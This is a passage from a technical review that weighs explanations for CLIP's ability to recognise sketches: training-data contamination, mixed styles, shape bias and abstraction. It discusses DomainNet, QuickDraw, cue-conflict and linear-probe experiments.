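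The comparison has some merit because pruning thinned out close matches for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. No class should therefore have gained a large advantage over the others, and Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP combines class and style best under such conditions. But the roughly 12 million renditions left after pruning could have included some drawings of terriers, in which case the model had less combining to do. Kempf and colleagues say only that compositional generalisation could be the main reason for the high score, and that other factors need to be ruled out.

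### Captions, encoders and larger datasets

Mixed styles also helped the classifiers trained without captions, so the benefit of variety does not depend on learning from captions. Adding the four other styles to training raised the classifiers' accuracy on sketches by 12.4 points, compared with 10.6 for CLIP. When clip art was left out of training and used as the test style, the classifiers scored 30.8 per cent and CLIP 27.4.

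Kempf and colleagues still find CLIP somewhat more robust in most comparisons, especially when the training mixture includes part of the test style. They suggest that its captions may be richer than class labels. This could be true of the ImageNet photographs, whose captions contain titles and descriptions, but the DomainNet captions give little more than the class and, half the time, the style. The experiment therefore does not show how much full captions of drawings would help.

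Mixed training also helped other image encoders, but much less. Adding the other styles raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on sketches from 5.9 to 8.2 per cent, and that of a Swin transformer, a related design, from 11.3 to 15.2. The large gain appeared only with a ResNet, which matters because the best-known CLIP models are vision transformers. The transformers may have scored low because they had too little data to learn much in any style.

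The gain was also smaller with larger base datasets. In one set of runs, adding the four styles to ImageNet-Captions improved accuracy on sketches by 12.2 points. With CC3M and CC12M, two larger collections of captioned web images, the gains were 3.6 and 2.9 points. On clip art, the accuracy of the model based on CC3M fell slightly, from 32.2 to 31.6 per cent. Kempf and colleagues say this is probably because DomainNet made up a smaller share of these mixtures and the web collections already contained drawings. CC12M has many sketches and clip-art images, so the model trained only on CC12M and DomainNet's photographs had still trained on drawings, and it scored 48.3 per cent on sketches.

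The small gain in data that is already varied could mean that the first few styles teach most of the shared features, or that DomainNet's images were too few to matter. In the LAION experiments, removing renditions from the training data more than halved accuracy on renditions. This is better evidence that non-photographic images matter at larger scale, but it doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of training on the test style itself.

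### Features in the final embedding

If mixed styles build shared features, a model trained on more styles should use more of the same features for a sketch of a penguin and a photograph of one. To check this, Kempf and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features chosen from a large learned set. For an image embedding $a$, it computes a list of feature activations $f$, reconstructs the embedding from them as $\hat{a}$, and learns by minimising

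$$\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second keeps the total activation low, so that most features are zero for any one image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, four times the number of dimensions in the embedding.

For each class in each style, the researchers counted how many images had each feature among their 20 most active. They then listed the most frequent features for the same class in two styles, such as penguin sketches and penguin paintings, and measured what percentage of features the two lists shared. They did this with lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 features and averaged the results over these lengths, the 15 test classes and all pairs of styles that included the test style.

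Adding four styles to the training data raised the proportion of features shared between sketches and other styles by 4.1 percentage points, compared with the model trained without DomainNet's drawings and paintings. With clip art as the test style, the increase was 7.1 points. When the training mixture also included part of the test style, the increases were 3.4 points for sketches and 6.9 for clip art. These differences are small, since 4.1 points on a list of 20 features is less than one extra shared feature.

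The analysis used the CC12M models, because the autoencoder found only poor features in the models based on ImageNet-Captions. The ImageNet-Captions models had the large gains in accuracy, so the evidence about features comes from models that gained only about three points on sketches. Feature sharing and accuracy rose together, and both rose more for clip art than for sketches. But the mixture with the most sharing was not the most accurate. For both test styles, including part of the style in training gave slightly less sharing and slightly higher accuracy than leaving it out.

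### The QuickDraw failure

More variety did not help with QuickDraw, a set of drawings that people made in an online game. After training on all the other styles and on QuickDraw images of 330 classes, CLIP correctly labelled 50.7 per cent of QuickDraw images from those 330 classes, but only 1.7 per cent of those from the 15 test classes. The model could therefore tell hundreds of classes apart in these drawings, but it could not use what it had learned from photographs, paintings and sketches of penguins to recognise a QuickDraw penguin.

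CLIP models trained on far more data also have trouble with QuickDraw. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* that an existing CLIP model has low zero-shot accuracy on it. Even after they adapted the model using correctly labelled drawings, it scored 49.9 per cent on QuickDraw, compared with 66.6 per cent on DomainNet's sketches and 85.3 per cent on its photographs.

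Kempf and colleagues first suspected the QuickDraw captions, about half of which contained the word "quickdraw" or "doodle". Since these drawings look so unlike other images, the model might have lowered its loss by putting them all in a separate region, near captions with those words, without matching them to captions such as "an image of a penguin". In a plot of the embeddings, the QuickDraw images did lie apart from all the others.

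The researchers then trained a new model whose DomainNet captions used only neutral words such as "image" and "picture". In the plot of this model's embeddings, the QuickDraw images lay among those of the other styles, so the wording had caused the separation. But accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent on the classes that had QuickDraw images in training and to 0.7 per cent on the test classes.

The plot shows overlap between whole styles, which is not enough to show that the highest layers place sketches and photographs of the same thing together. Zero-shot classification uses only an image's final embedding, so if QuickDraw penguins had nearly the same embeddings as photographs of penguins, they would get nearly the same labels. Most of them are mislabelled, so their embeddings must be somewhere else, perhaps near photographs of other things. A claim that the high layers group images by idea has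 to be checked class by class, on classes that had no training images in that style.

Even a successful check would not show how the model maps the drawings to the right place. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a separate route through its earlier layers for QuickDraw images. That route would work for classes the model had seen as QuickDraw images in training. To recognise other classes in that style, the model would need features learned from other styles, and those would be on a different route.

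The classifiers without captions suggest another possible cause. Those trained on the other styles but on no QuickDraw images labelled 10.1 per cent of the QuickDraw test images correctly. When the training data also included QuickDraw images of the other 330 classes, the score fell to 0.7 per cent. The classifiers again seem to be using the shortcut of giving every drawing in this style the label of a class that training paired with the style. QuickDraw has more than three times as many images as clip art, which may strengthen the effect. The shortcut is probably not the whole explanation, because Kempf and colleagues also judge that CLIP fails when the training data contains no QuickDraw images. But it could explain much of the difference between 50.7 and 1.7 per cent without any separate route.

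### Comparing the intermediate layers

To look for a separate route, the researchers used two measures on the model with neutral captions. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how a layer represents the classes in two styles. For each style, one averages the layer's activations over the images of each class and computes the similarity of every pair of classes. This gives one table of similarities for photographs, $K$, and another for QuickDraw, $L$. Their alignment is

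$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the entries of the two tables rise and fall together. CKA is high if, for example, lions are close to dogs and far from tractors in both styles. QuickDraw had the lowest alignment with the other styles, and the gap was wider for the test classes than for the other classes.

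CKA does not directly measure whether two styles use the same features. If photographs activated one set of neurons and drawings another, but the classes had the same pattern of similarities within each set, CKA would be 1. A low value could also be a result of the model's failure to recognise drawings. If the model cannot tell a QuickDraw lion from a QuickDraw tractor, the similarities between classes will differ from those for photographs, whether or not the two styles use the same features. *Dogs aren't Cars* gives another reason for caution in its comparisons of different vision models. The models with the least capacity aligned most closely under CKA, and much of the agreement came from broad categories. When the images showed only breeds of dog, the models' representations disagreed more.

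Kempf and colleagues call the second measure mechanistic similarity. It compares circuits, meaning the neurons that matter most for a prediction and the connections between them. For each class in each style, they estimated how much setting a neuron's activation to zero would change the score for the correct class. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so they approximated the effect from gradients. They kept the top 10 per cent of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most.

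They then compared the circuits for one class in two styles, such as QuickDraw dogs and painted dogs. One measure divides the number of neurons the two circuits share in a layer by the number that appear in either. If each circuit has 100 neurons in a layer and 40 are shared, the result is 40/160, or 0.25. By this measure, QuickDraw circuits overlapped least with those of the other styles, especially for the test classes.

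The other comparison, the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, also takes the connections into account. It gives each neuron a new label based on its own label and those of its neighbours, and repeats this three times. It then counts the labels that the two circuits have in common. The score runs from 0 to 1. The table shows each style's average similarity to the others.

| Style | All classes | 15 test classes |
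|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| Photographs | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Sketches | 0.273 | 0.275 |
| Paintings | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| Infographics | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| QuickDraw | 0.218 | 0.211 |

QuickDraw has the lowest score, as the explanation predicts, but only by a small margin. Across all classes it is 0.028 below infographics, which are 0.035 below clip art. The score is also nearly the same for the classes with QuickDraw images in training (0.218), where accuracy is 46.2 per cent, and the test classes (0.211), where accuracy is 0.7 per cent. This does not refute the explanation, because a separate route could produce low scores for both groups, but it means that the score cannot predict which images the model will label correctly.

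Kempf and colleagues conclude that successful generalisation requires enough sharing in the intermediate layers. Their evidence is a correlation across six styles that depends heavily on QuickDraw, the one style where generalisation fails. QuickDraw also looks less like the other styles than they look like one another, which could lower both circuit similarity and accuracy without one causing the other. A stronger test would change the amount of sharing directly, for example by training the intermediate layers to process QuickDraw dogs and photographs of dogs similarly, and then measure accuracy on QuickDraw penguins.

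## The case that shape, not meaning, carries over

A pencil drawing of a teapot shows the same spout, handle and lid as a photograph, but not the glaze. A model that has learned the outline of teapots from photographs could label the drawing by its outline, even if nothing in the model's high layers is organised by meaning.

A black-and-white line drawing contains little except contours, so any model that labels one correctly must use them. The shape and abstraction accounts differ on how the model gets from contours to label. The shape account holds that the features photographs and drawings share describe outlines and parts, and that training merely attaches a name to them. The abstraction account holds that the high layers have features for the subject itself, and that an outline is only one thing that can activate them.

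The shape account must also explain why the ResNet-101 does so badly on sketches, even though the photographs it was trained on were full of contours. The usual answer is that ordinary classifiers rely on texture rather than shape.

### A cat with elephant skin

That answer comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs are convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets. The researchers first showed silhouettes and edge drawings to people and to four ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings, but perhaps only because they had never trained on such images. The researchers therefore wanted fairly natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture indicated different answers.

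The researchers made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example is a tabby cat with the skin of an elephant, which a ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with 64 per cent probability. The full test, called cue conflict, combines 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. All four networks had classified the original pictures correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

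Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

The 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category do not count towards shape bias. If a model gives the shape category for 450 of the other 1,200 images, the texture category for 300 and something else for 450 (invented figures), its shape bias is 60 per cent.

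People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The four networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent, with the ResNet-50 at 22.1. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. It had learned from the usual class labels, so a network can come to prefer shape without captions. But the repainted pictures also mix styles, so the result is equally good evidence for the account that mixed styles build shared features.

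### Shape bias in CLIP models

CLIP models rely on shape more than most classifiers do, though less than people do. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models that had no training on image-text pairs. The CLIP models, including those with convolutional image encoders, had the stronger shape bias. Fine-tuning them on ImageNet's photographs with class labels weakened this bias, but fine-tuning on the same photographs with a contrastive loss hardly changed it. The table gives shape bias in per cent for two sizes of vision transformer.

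| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned with class labels | Fine-tuned with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 57.5 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

The photographs alone cannot explain the drop, because both kinds of fine-tuning used them. Tu and colleagues suspect that matching images to text preserves the preference for shape. Contrastive fine-tuning may also change the image encoder less, because it continues the task the encoder was trained on.

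Model size does not explain the bias either. Of two models trained on the same 80 million LAION images, the larger ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54 per cent, nine points below the smaller ViT-B/32. Larger models usually do better on sketches, so their extra accuracy probably comes from something other than a stronger preference for shape. Fine-tuning at a higher image resolution lowered the shape bias in all seven pairs that Tu and colleagues compared, perhaps because finer detail makes texture more useful.

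Sketches in the training data can also produce a shape bias. In *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023), a small ResNet had a shape bias of 20 per cent after learning to classify ImageNet and 29 per cent after contrastive training on photographs alone. Contrastive training on photographs paired with sketches, without captions, raised it to 46 per cent. CLIP's training data probably included millions of drawings, so its shape bias could result from the contamination described earlier rather than being a separate cause of its accuracy on sketches.

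Other training methods have the same effect. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports shape-based recognition in models whose training on labelled images imitates the development of human sight. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language during training shifts classifiers towards shape.

### From texture to shape during training

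The preference for shape develops gradually. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, from random initialisation to the 65th pass through its training data. They repeated the cue-conflict test throughout training, letting the model choose only between each image's shape and texture categories. The model strongly preferred texture early in training, and this preference then declined.

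They also measured how well the model's embeddings agreed with people's ratings of image quality. They used a collection of pictures with distorted copies that people had rated, and checked whether the copies rated worst also had the embeddings least like the original's. This agreement peaked early and then fell. Sensitivity to noise fell too, meaning that later checkpoints lost a smaller share of their accuracy when pictures contained random specks. Across the checkpoints, texture bias correlated at 0.85 with agreement on image quality and at 0.62 with sensitivity to noise.

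During training, the model came to prefer shape, as people do, but its judgments of image quality drifted away from theirs. Both changes make sense if it was learning to ignore fine detail that captions seldom mention. People see at once that a photograph is grainy, but a model that ignores grain gives the clean and grainy copies nearly the same embedding. However, any two measures that decline over training will correlate, and Hernández-Cámara and colleagues studied a single model and did not test it on sketches. They describe the later representations as more abstract, meaning based on shape and less dependent on texture.

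### Doubts about the test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises anything. A model that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. Style transfer also mixes the cues badly. In one image, the texture of elephant skin obscures a keyboard. People agreed with one another much less when naming the texture than when naming the shape.

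Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate images for shape and texture, taken from categories that people recognise mainly by one or the other. They fitted linear classifiers to three frozen CLIP models trained on LAION. Only one of the three showed a statistically significant preference for shape on the old test, but all three did on the new one. DINOv2, a family of models trained on images without captions, also showed this preference on the new test.

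Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, remove one kind of information from a photograph, rather than setting cues in conflict, and measure how much accuracy remains. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into a grid of squares and shuffle them. Shuffling nine large squares mainly disturbs the overall outline, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up the parts. To reduce texture, they smooth surfaces while preserving edges. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained. DeiT is a vision transformer trained without captions.

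| | Nine squares | 36 squares | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when smoothing reduced the texture in images, but lost most of it when the parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. If they are right, this weakens the usual explanation that ordinary classifiers fail on sketches because they prefer texture, since a line drawing preserves the shape of many parts. The unfamiliar look of pencil lines on white paper might matter more. However, the smoothing left about half the texture by the researchers' own measure.

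CLIP kept three-quarters of its accuracy on photographs cut into 36 squares and shuffled, which broke up the objects' outlines. It can therefore recognise many photographed objects without intact outlines, even though it usually classifies by outline when the texture suggests a different object.

A third test measures whether a model registers how the parts of an object are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes sets of 16 square patches, made with an image generator, that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a model cannot tell them apart by local texture, and it scores only if it labels both correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

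Across 86 models, this score had a correlation of only 0.64 with shape bias. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on the score. A vision transformer trained on class labels scored 24 per cent, while a SigLIP vision transformer trained on image-text pairs, with about the same ImageNet accuracy, scored 78. But DINOv2 models, which are trained without captions, were also among the best, so models can learn how parts fit together without captions.

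Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested whether models and people misclassified the same ImageNet-Sketch images more often than chance would predict. Most networks made errors like one another's and unlike people's. CLIP's errors were much closer to people's, but so were those of a convolutional network trained on 940 million web images without CLIP's loss. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's loss generalised poorly across their whole set of altered images. A human-like pattern of errors on sketches therefore seems to depend on large and varied training data at least as much as on matching images to text.

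### Asking for shape or texture

Many chatbots that accept pictures consist of a language model attached to an image encoder, often CLIP's. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave such systems the cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. The systems' shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 per cent, and most were above CLIP's ViT-L/14, which had roughly 60 per cent.

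The evidence that language makes vision rely more on shape is mixed when each system is compared with its own encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues report this comparison for 11 systems, of which five had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six a lower one. Four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction.

Changing the wording of the question also moved one system's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent, with little change in accuracy. The researchers asked it to identify either the shape or the texture, and had another language model search for more effective prompts. Moving the bias towards texture was generally easier than moving it towards shape. Similarly, people told to ignore shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent.

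For the prompt to have this effect, the encoder's output must contain both cues. The language model usually chose one of them with near certainty. In one system, the top two answers were the shape category and the texture category in only 18 per cent of cases. Shape bias therefore measures which cue decides the answer, and it can be high even when the encoder retains texture. This fits the style-separable reading better than the style-invariant one. However, these systems often take their input from many patch vectors rather than the single embedding used in zero-shot classification, and that embedding may contain less information.

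### Sketches with fewer and fewer lines

If models use contours to apply labels learned from photographs to sketches, they should recognise sketches less well as the contours become sparser. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) contains about 90,000 sketches that can be used to test this, covering 128 kinds of object, such as lions and banjos. More than 5,000 people each saw a photograph with the object's name and had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw a recognisable example of that kind of object. Sketches made under shorter time limits had fewer strokes.

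In a second task, about 1,700 people, some of whom had also drawn for the project, named a sample of 8,192 sketches. They chose from 1,854 labels and could make up to five guesses per sketch. On average, 3 per cent of the labels for four-second sketches were correct, compared with 20 per cent for 32-second sketches. These figures are low partly because near-synonyms counted as errors and at most one of a person's guesses for each sketch could be right. Wrong answers tended to be related to the right one, more so for detailed sketches.

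Mukherjee and colleagues tested 17 models, including a CLIP vision transformer. All became less accurate as the sketches became sparser. CLIP was among the most accurate and the closest to people, but even the best-matched models agreed with people far less than people agreed with one another. They differed over which sketches were hard, how widely the answers spread, and how closely the wrong answers were related to the right one.

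The test provides limited evidence of CLIP's zero-shot ability, because the researchers fitted a linear classifier to each model's features using sketches of the same 128 kinds of object. The results therefore show what the features contain, not whether a label learned from photographs carries over to sketches. The classifiers also chose among 128 labels while people chose among 1,854, so their accuracy cannot be compared directly. Confusing related objects does not prove that a model groups drawings by meaning. If a model labels a hurriedly drawn lion "tiger", either the similar meaning or the similar outline could explain the error.

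The project also tested CLIPasso, a program that draws by adjusting a fixed number of strokes until CLIP's activations for the drawing resemble those for a photograph. People recognised its drawings about as often as drawings by humans at each of four levels of detail. Its 32-stroke drawings also received much the same range of labels as people's 32-second sketches, but the labels for its four-stroke drawings differed more from those for four-second sketches. This may be partly because a person with four seconds draws whatever distinguishes the kind of thing, such as a rabbit's ears, while CLIPasso has to match a particular photograph. CLIPasso also matches activations from several intermediate layers, so its failures cannot be attributed to the high layers alone.

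Later systems draw differently but have not closed this gap. *SketchAgent* (2025), which has a multimodal language model draw stroke by stroke, still describes the abstraction in human sketching as hard to capture. In *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, 11 of 14 recent models used more ink than people. Claude Opus 5 used 3.7 times as much and GPT-6 Astra about twice as much, although a creativity test does not require drawing with little ink.

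Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) found in *O3SLM* that large vision-language models struggled with hand-drawn sketches, mainly, they argued, because of a lack of training data that combines sketches, photographs and instructions. *SEA* (2026) introduces 23,100 human sketches of 300 classes, annotated with the typical elements of the object that each sketch includes. Researchers can use these annotations to check whether a model's success depends on a few distinctive parts or on how much line is drawn.

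### Where contours run out

Shape can explain much of what CLIP does on ImageNet-Sketch, where many pictures are clean line drawings in a standard view. It can also explain how CLIP recognises plush toys, embroidery and tattoos, which change the material but often preserve the outline. It cannot explain why one neuron responds to a spider, a man in a costume and a written name, or why a hat with a slogan activates the Trump neuron. Reading clearly matters in such cases, and *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP follows a printed colour word over the colour of its ink. But few test sketches require CLIP to connect things that differ in shape, so it could make all these connections and still label a drawing of a teapot by its spout.

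The experiments on training data are a more serious problem for the shape account. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on photographs alone, and it did badly on renditions even though the photographs contained the contours of millions of objects. *MindSet* (2024) likewise notes that networks need training on line drawings to recognise them as well as people do. Contours in photographs are evidently not enough. Training also has to make the model rely on contours when everything else is missing, and drawings and mixed styles are the best-supported candidates for the training data that does this.

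Relying on shape is a modest form of abstraction. A feature that detects cat-shaped outlines in fur, ink and elephant skin carries over to new conditions, as the definition by Bernardi and colleagues requires. The model also has to give one name to many outlines, since a sleeping dog and a running dog have little contour in common. But any good classifier of photographs does this, whether or not it was trained with captions. OpenAI's "loose semantic collection of ideas" also requires features that group things by subject even when they share no outline.

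## Where the explanations disagree and which tests separate them

Some of the four explanations can be true together. For example, the training data may explain why useful features formed, while abstraction explains how they work.

The contamination account and abstraction conflict only if training on sketches gives the model a separate detector for each style, so that it learns "sketch of a dog" separately from "photo of a dog". *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) illustrates this kind of coding with berries. If each neuron responds only to one combination of colour and shape, a classifier can learn to tell red from blue among berries of one shape, but what it learns does not carry over to berries of another shape. An image-text model that worked this way would recognise sketches only of classes it had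 seen sketched in training.

The mixed-styles account describes one way that abstraction could arise. It differs from the contamination account over whether a model needs sketches or can learn enough from clip art and paintings, and from the view of OpenAI's researchers, who credit captions as the cause. The shape account differs from abstraction over whether the shared features respond to outlines or to subjects. Both predict the same label for a clean line drawing, so accuracy on such drawings cannot decide between them.

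### What each explanation predicts

In this table, "separate detectors" is the strict version of the contamination account. The looser version, in which training on sketches produces shared features, makes the same predictions about those features as the abstraction account.

| Test | Abstraction | Separate detectors | Mixed styles | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on photographs only | No firm prediction | Sketches fail | Large loss on sketches | Small loss |
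| Remove sketches, keep other styles | Small loss | Sketches fail | Small loss | Small loss |
| Hold out sketches of some classes | Those classes still do well | Those classes fail | They do well if the other styles are varied | They do well if photographs show the same outline |
| Keep the images, remove the captions | Large loss, if captions are the cause | Little change | Little change | Little change |
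| Put shape and texture in conflict | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | More shape choices with more training styles | More shape choices in models that are better on sketches |
| Fit a probe on photographs, test it on sketches | Close to the ceiling in the high layers | Near chance, even where the ceiling is high | Closer to the ceiling with more training styles | Close to the ceiling only for classes with a stable outline |
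| Switch off features shared across styles | Photographs and sketches both suffer | Sketches suffer little | Both suffer | Both suffer, and the features respond to outlines |

### Changing the training data

Removing only the sketches from the training data can separate the contamination account from the mixed-styles account, whereas both predict a large drop in performance after training on photographs alone. Kempf and colleagues ran this test with DomainNet. They suggest repeating it at a larger scale by sorting LAION into individual styles, which they lacked the computing power to do.

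The main confound is renditions left in the training data of a supposedly photo-only model, because they raise its score and so appear to support the shape account. Filtering them out more strictly leaves much less data to train on. At its default setting, the classifier that Mayilvahanan and colleagues built for natural images had a precision of 79 per cent and labelled about 61 per cent of LAION-200M as natural. Raising the precision to 98 per cent cut that share to 28 per cent. The comparison model therefore has to train on a random sample of the same size, or the effect of having less data would be mistaken for an effect of style.

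Holding out pairs of class and style tests compositional generalisation. The most varied mixture that Kempf and colleagues used covered all but 15 of DomainNet's 2,070 combinations. Web data probably covers a far smaller share of the possible combinations of its own classes and styles.

The main confound in this test is that the model may give every sketch the name of a class that had sketches in training. One remedy is to let the model choose only among the held-out classes, so that no option has an advantage.

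Another approach is to leave out the text vectors. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes fitting a small non-linear classifier to a model's features for some combinations and testing it on the others. This tests the image features directly, but a flexible classifier may do some of the combining itself. Uselis and colleagues consider only linear classifiers because a sufficiently powerful classifier could memorise the answers and make almost any encoder appear to combine concepts.

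### Keeping the images and removing the captions

If captions cause abstraction, a model trained on the same images without captions should do worse on sketches. The usual comparison is with a classifier trained on class labels, but a label is also a kind of caption. Labelling both a photograph and a drawing "dog" trains the network to group them, so this comparison tests whether full captions add anything to names. To remove the information in labels as well, researchers would have to train on images alone.

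Changing the task usually changes the training procedure too. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP for 32 passes through the data in batches of 1,024, and the classifiers for 90 passes in batches of 256 with a different optimisation method. They also merged 450 ImageNet classes into DomainNet's broader ones, so the classifiers had no separate labels for dog breeds, but the ImageNet captions could still mention the breed. A difference in accuracy between CLIP and the classifiers could come from any of these changes.

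### Shape against texture, and shape against meaning

If the shape account is right, then among models equally accurate on photographs, those that choose shape more often in the cue-conflict test should also do better on sketches. The main confound is that training on drawings could produce both a preference for shape and accuracy on sketches.

However, the test does little to settle the dispute between shape and abstraction, because it doesn't separate shape from meaning. A test that did would need drawings of different things with similar outlines, such as a coiled rope and a coiled snake, and drawings of one thing with very different outlines, such as a snake coiled and stretched out. If the high layers group images by subject, the two snakes should be closer to each other than the coiled snake is to the rope. The outlines of the rope and the coiled snake would have to be nearly identical,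 or the model could tell them apart by small differences in contour.

### Carrying a probe from photographs to sketches

Bernardi and colleagues base their definition of abstraction on what they call cross-condition generalisation, which can be measured here by fitting a linear probe to photographs and testing it on sketches. The style is the condition that changes, and the class is the variable the probe decodes.

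An ordinary probe test mixes sketches and photographs in both the training and the test images. A probe can pass it by learning one rule for photographs and another for sketches, provided a single linear boundary fits both. Bernardi and colleagues compared ordinary probes with probes tested on unseen digits, using a small network that had learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and ordinary probes could recover all of them from the network's last hidden layer. Probes worked on digits they had not been trained on only for the two divisions that the network had learned to report.

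Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for the error to expect. Let $u_p$ be the step from the average cat photograph to the average dog photograph in the model's features, and $u_s$ the same step for sketches. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\alpha=\frac{u_p\cdot u_s}{\lVert u_p\rVert\,\lVert u_s\rVert}$$

If the sketches of each class are spread along the probe's direction in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probe's error on sketches is about

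$$P_{\text{error}}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_s\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Suppose the average dog sketch and cat sketch are 4 units apart and $\sigma$ is 1 (invented figures). The accuracy of the photo probe then depends only on $\alpha$.

| Cosine between the dog–cat steps | Accuracy on sketches (per cent) |
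|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7 |
| 0.5 | 84.1 |
| 0 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 15.9 |

If the model had separate detectors for each style, the cosine would be about 0 and the probe would perform at chance. A negative cosine would mean that whatever indicates a dog in photographs tends to indicate a cat in sketches.

The formula assumes that the sketches have been centred by subtracting the midpoint between the average dog sketch and the average cat sketch. Without centring, a shift that affects all sketches can lower accuracy even at a cosine of 1. If the sketch style moves every image 2 units towards "cat", for example, the probe labels nearly all the cat sketches correctly but only half the dog sketches, an accuracy of 75 per cent. Centring restores it to 97.7 per cent. The centred score shows whether the two styles share class directions, while the uncentred score shows whether a label carries over without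 adjustment. Researchers should report both, because zero-shot classification does not centre the sketches.

Researchers can also use the cosine itself as a score, which Bernardi and colleagues call parallelism. This score requires no training, but a high value does not guarantee that a probe will carry over. Sketches of dogs and cats may be too close together to separate, or the style step may point partly towards one class, as in the shift example.

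### Chance and ceiling

Guessing scores 50 per cent with two equally common classes and 0.1 per cent with ImageNet's 1,000. With few classes and styles, a score far above the guessing rate can be luck. Suppose tight clusters of dog and cat sketches lie at random places in a space with many dimensions. Each cluster falls on the correct side of the photo probe's boundary about half the time, so both do about one time in four, and the probe then scores 100 per cent although the styles share nothing. Bernardi and colleagues therefore moved their clusters to random positions many times, kept the shape of the scatter within each, and recorded how much the score varied. The score with the clusters in their original positions counts as abstraction only if it is clearly above that range.

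An untrained network of the same design is a useful second baseline for image-text models. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) points out that a linear probe can read out almost anything from a large enough set of random features. In the paper's simulation, probes even transferred to new conditions nearly as well on a very wide random network as on a trained one.

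The ceiling is the accuracy of a probe fitted to some sketches and tested on others. Johnston and Fusi treat this ordinary accuracy as the best case, which a perfectly abstract representation would reach. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, the ceiling is 97.7 per cent if the scatter is equal in all directions, so the photo probe's 84.1 per cent is about 70 per cent of the way from chance to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 86 per cent, the same score would mean that photos and sketches shared nearly all the readable class information.

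Researchers need to measure the ceiling at every layer, because the last layer may not be the best for drawings. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that probes on intermediate layers did much better on Quickdraw than probes on the final layer, in every model family tested. If a photo probe's accuracy on sketches is lower at the last layer than at a middle layer, only the ceiling shows whether the model has lost information about sketches or now encodes it differently for sketches and photos.

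### What a probe score can hide

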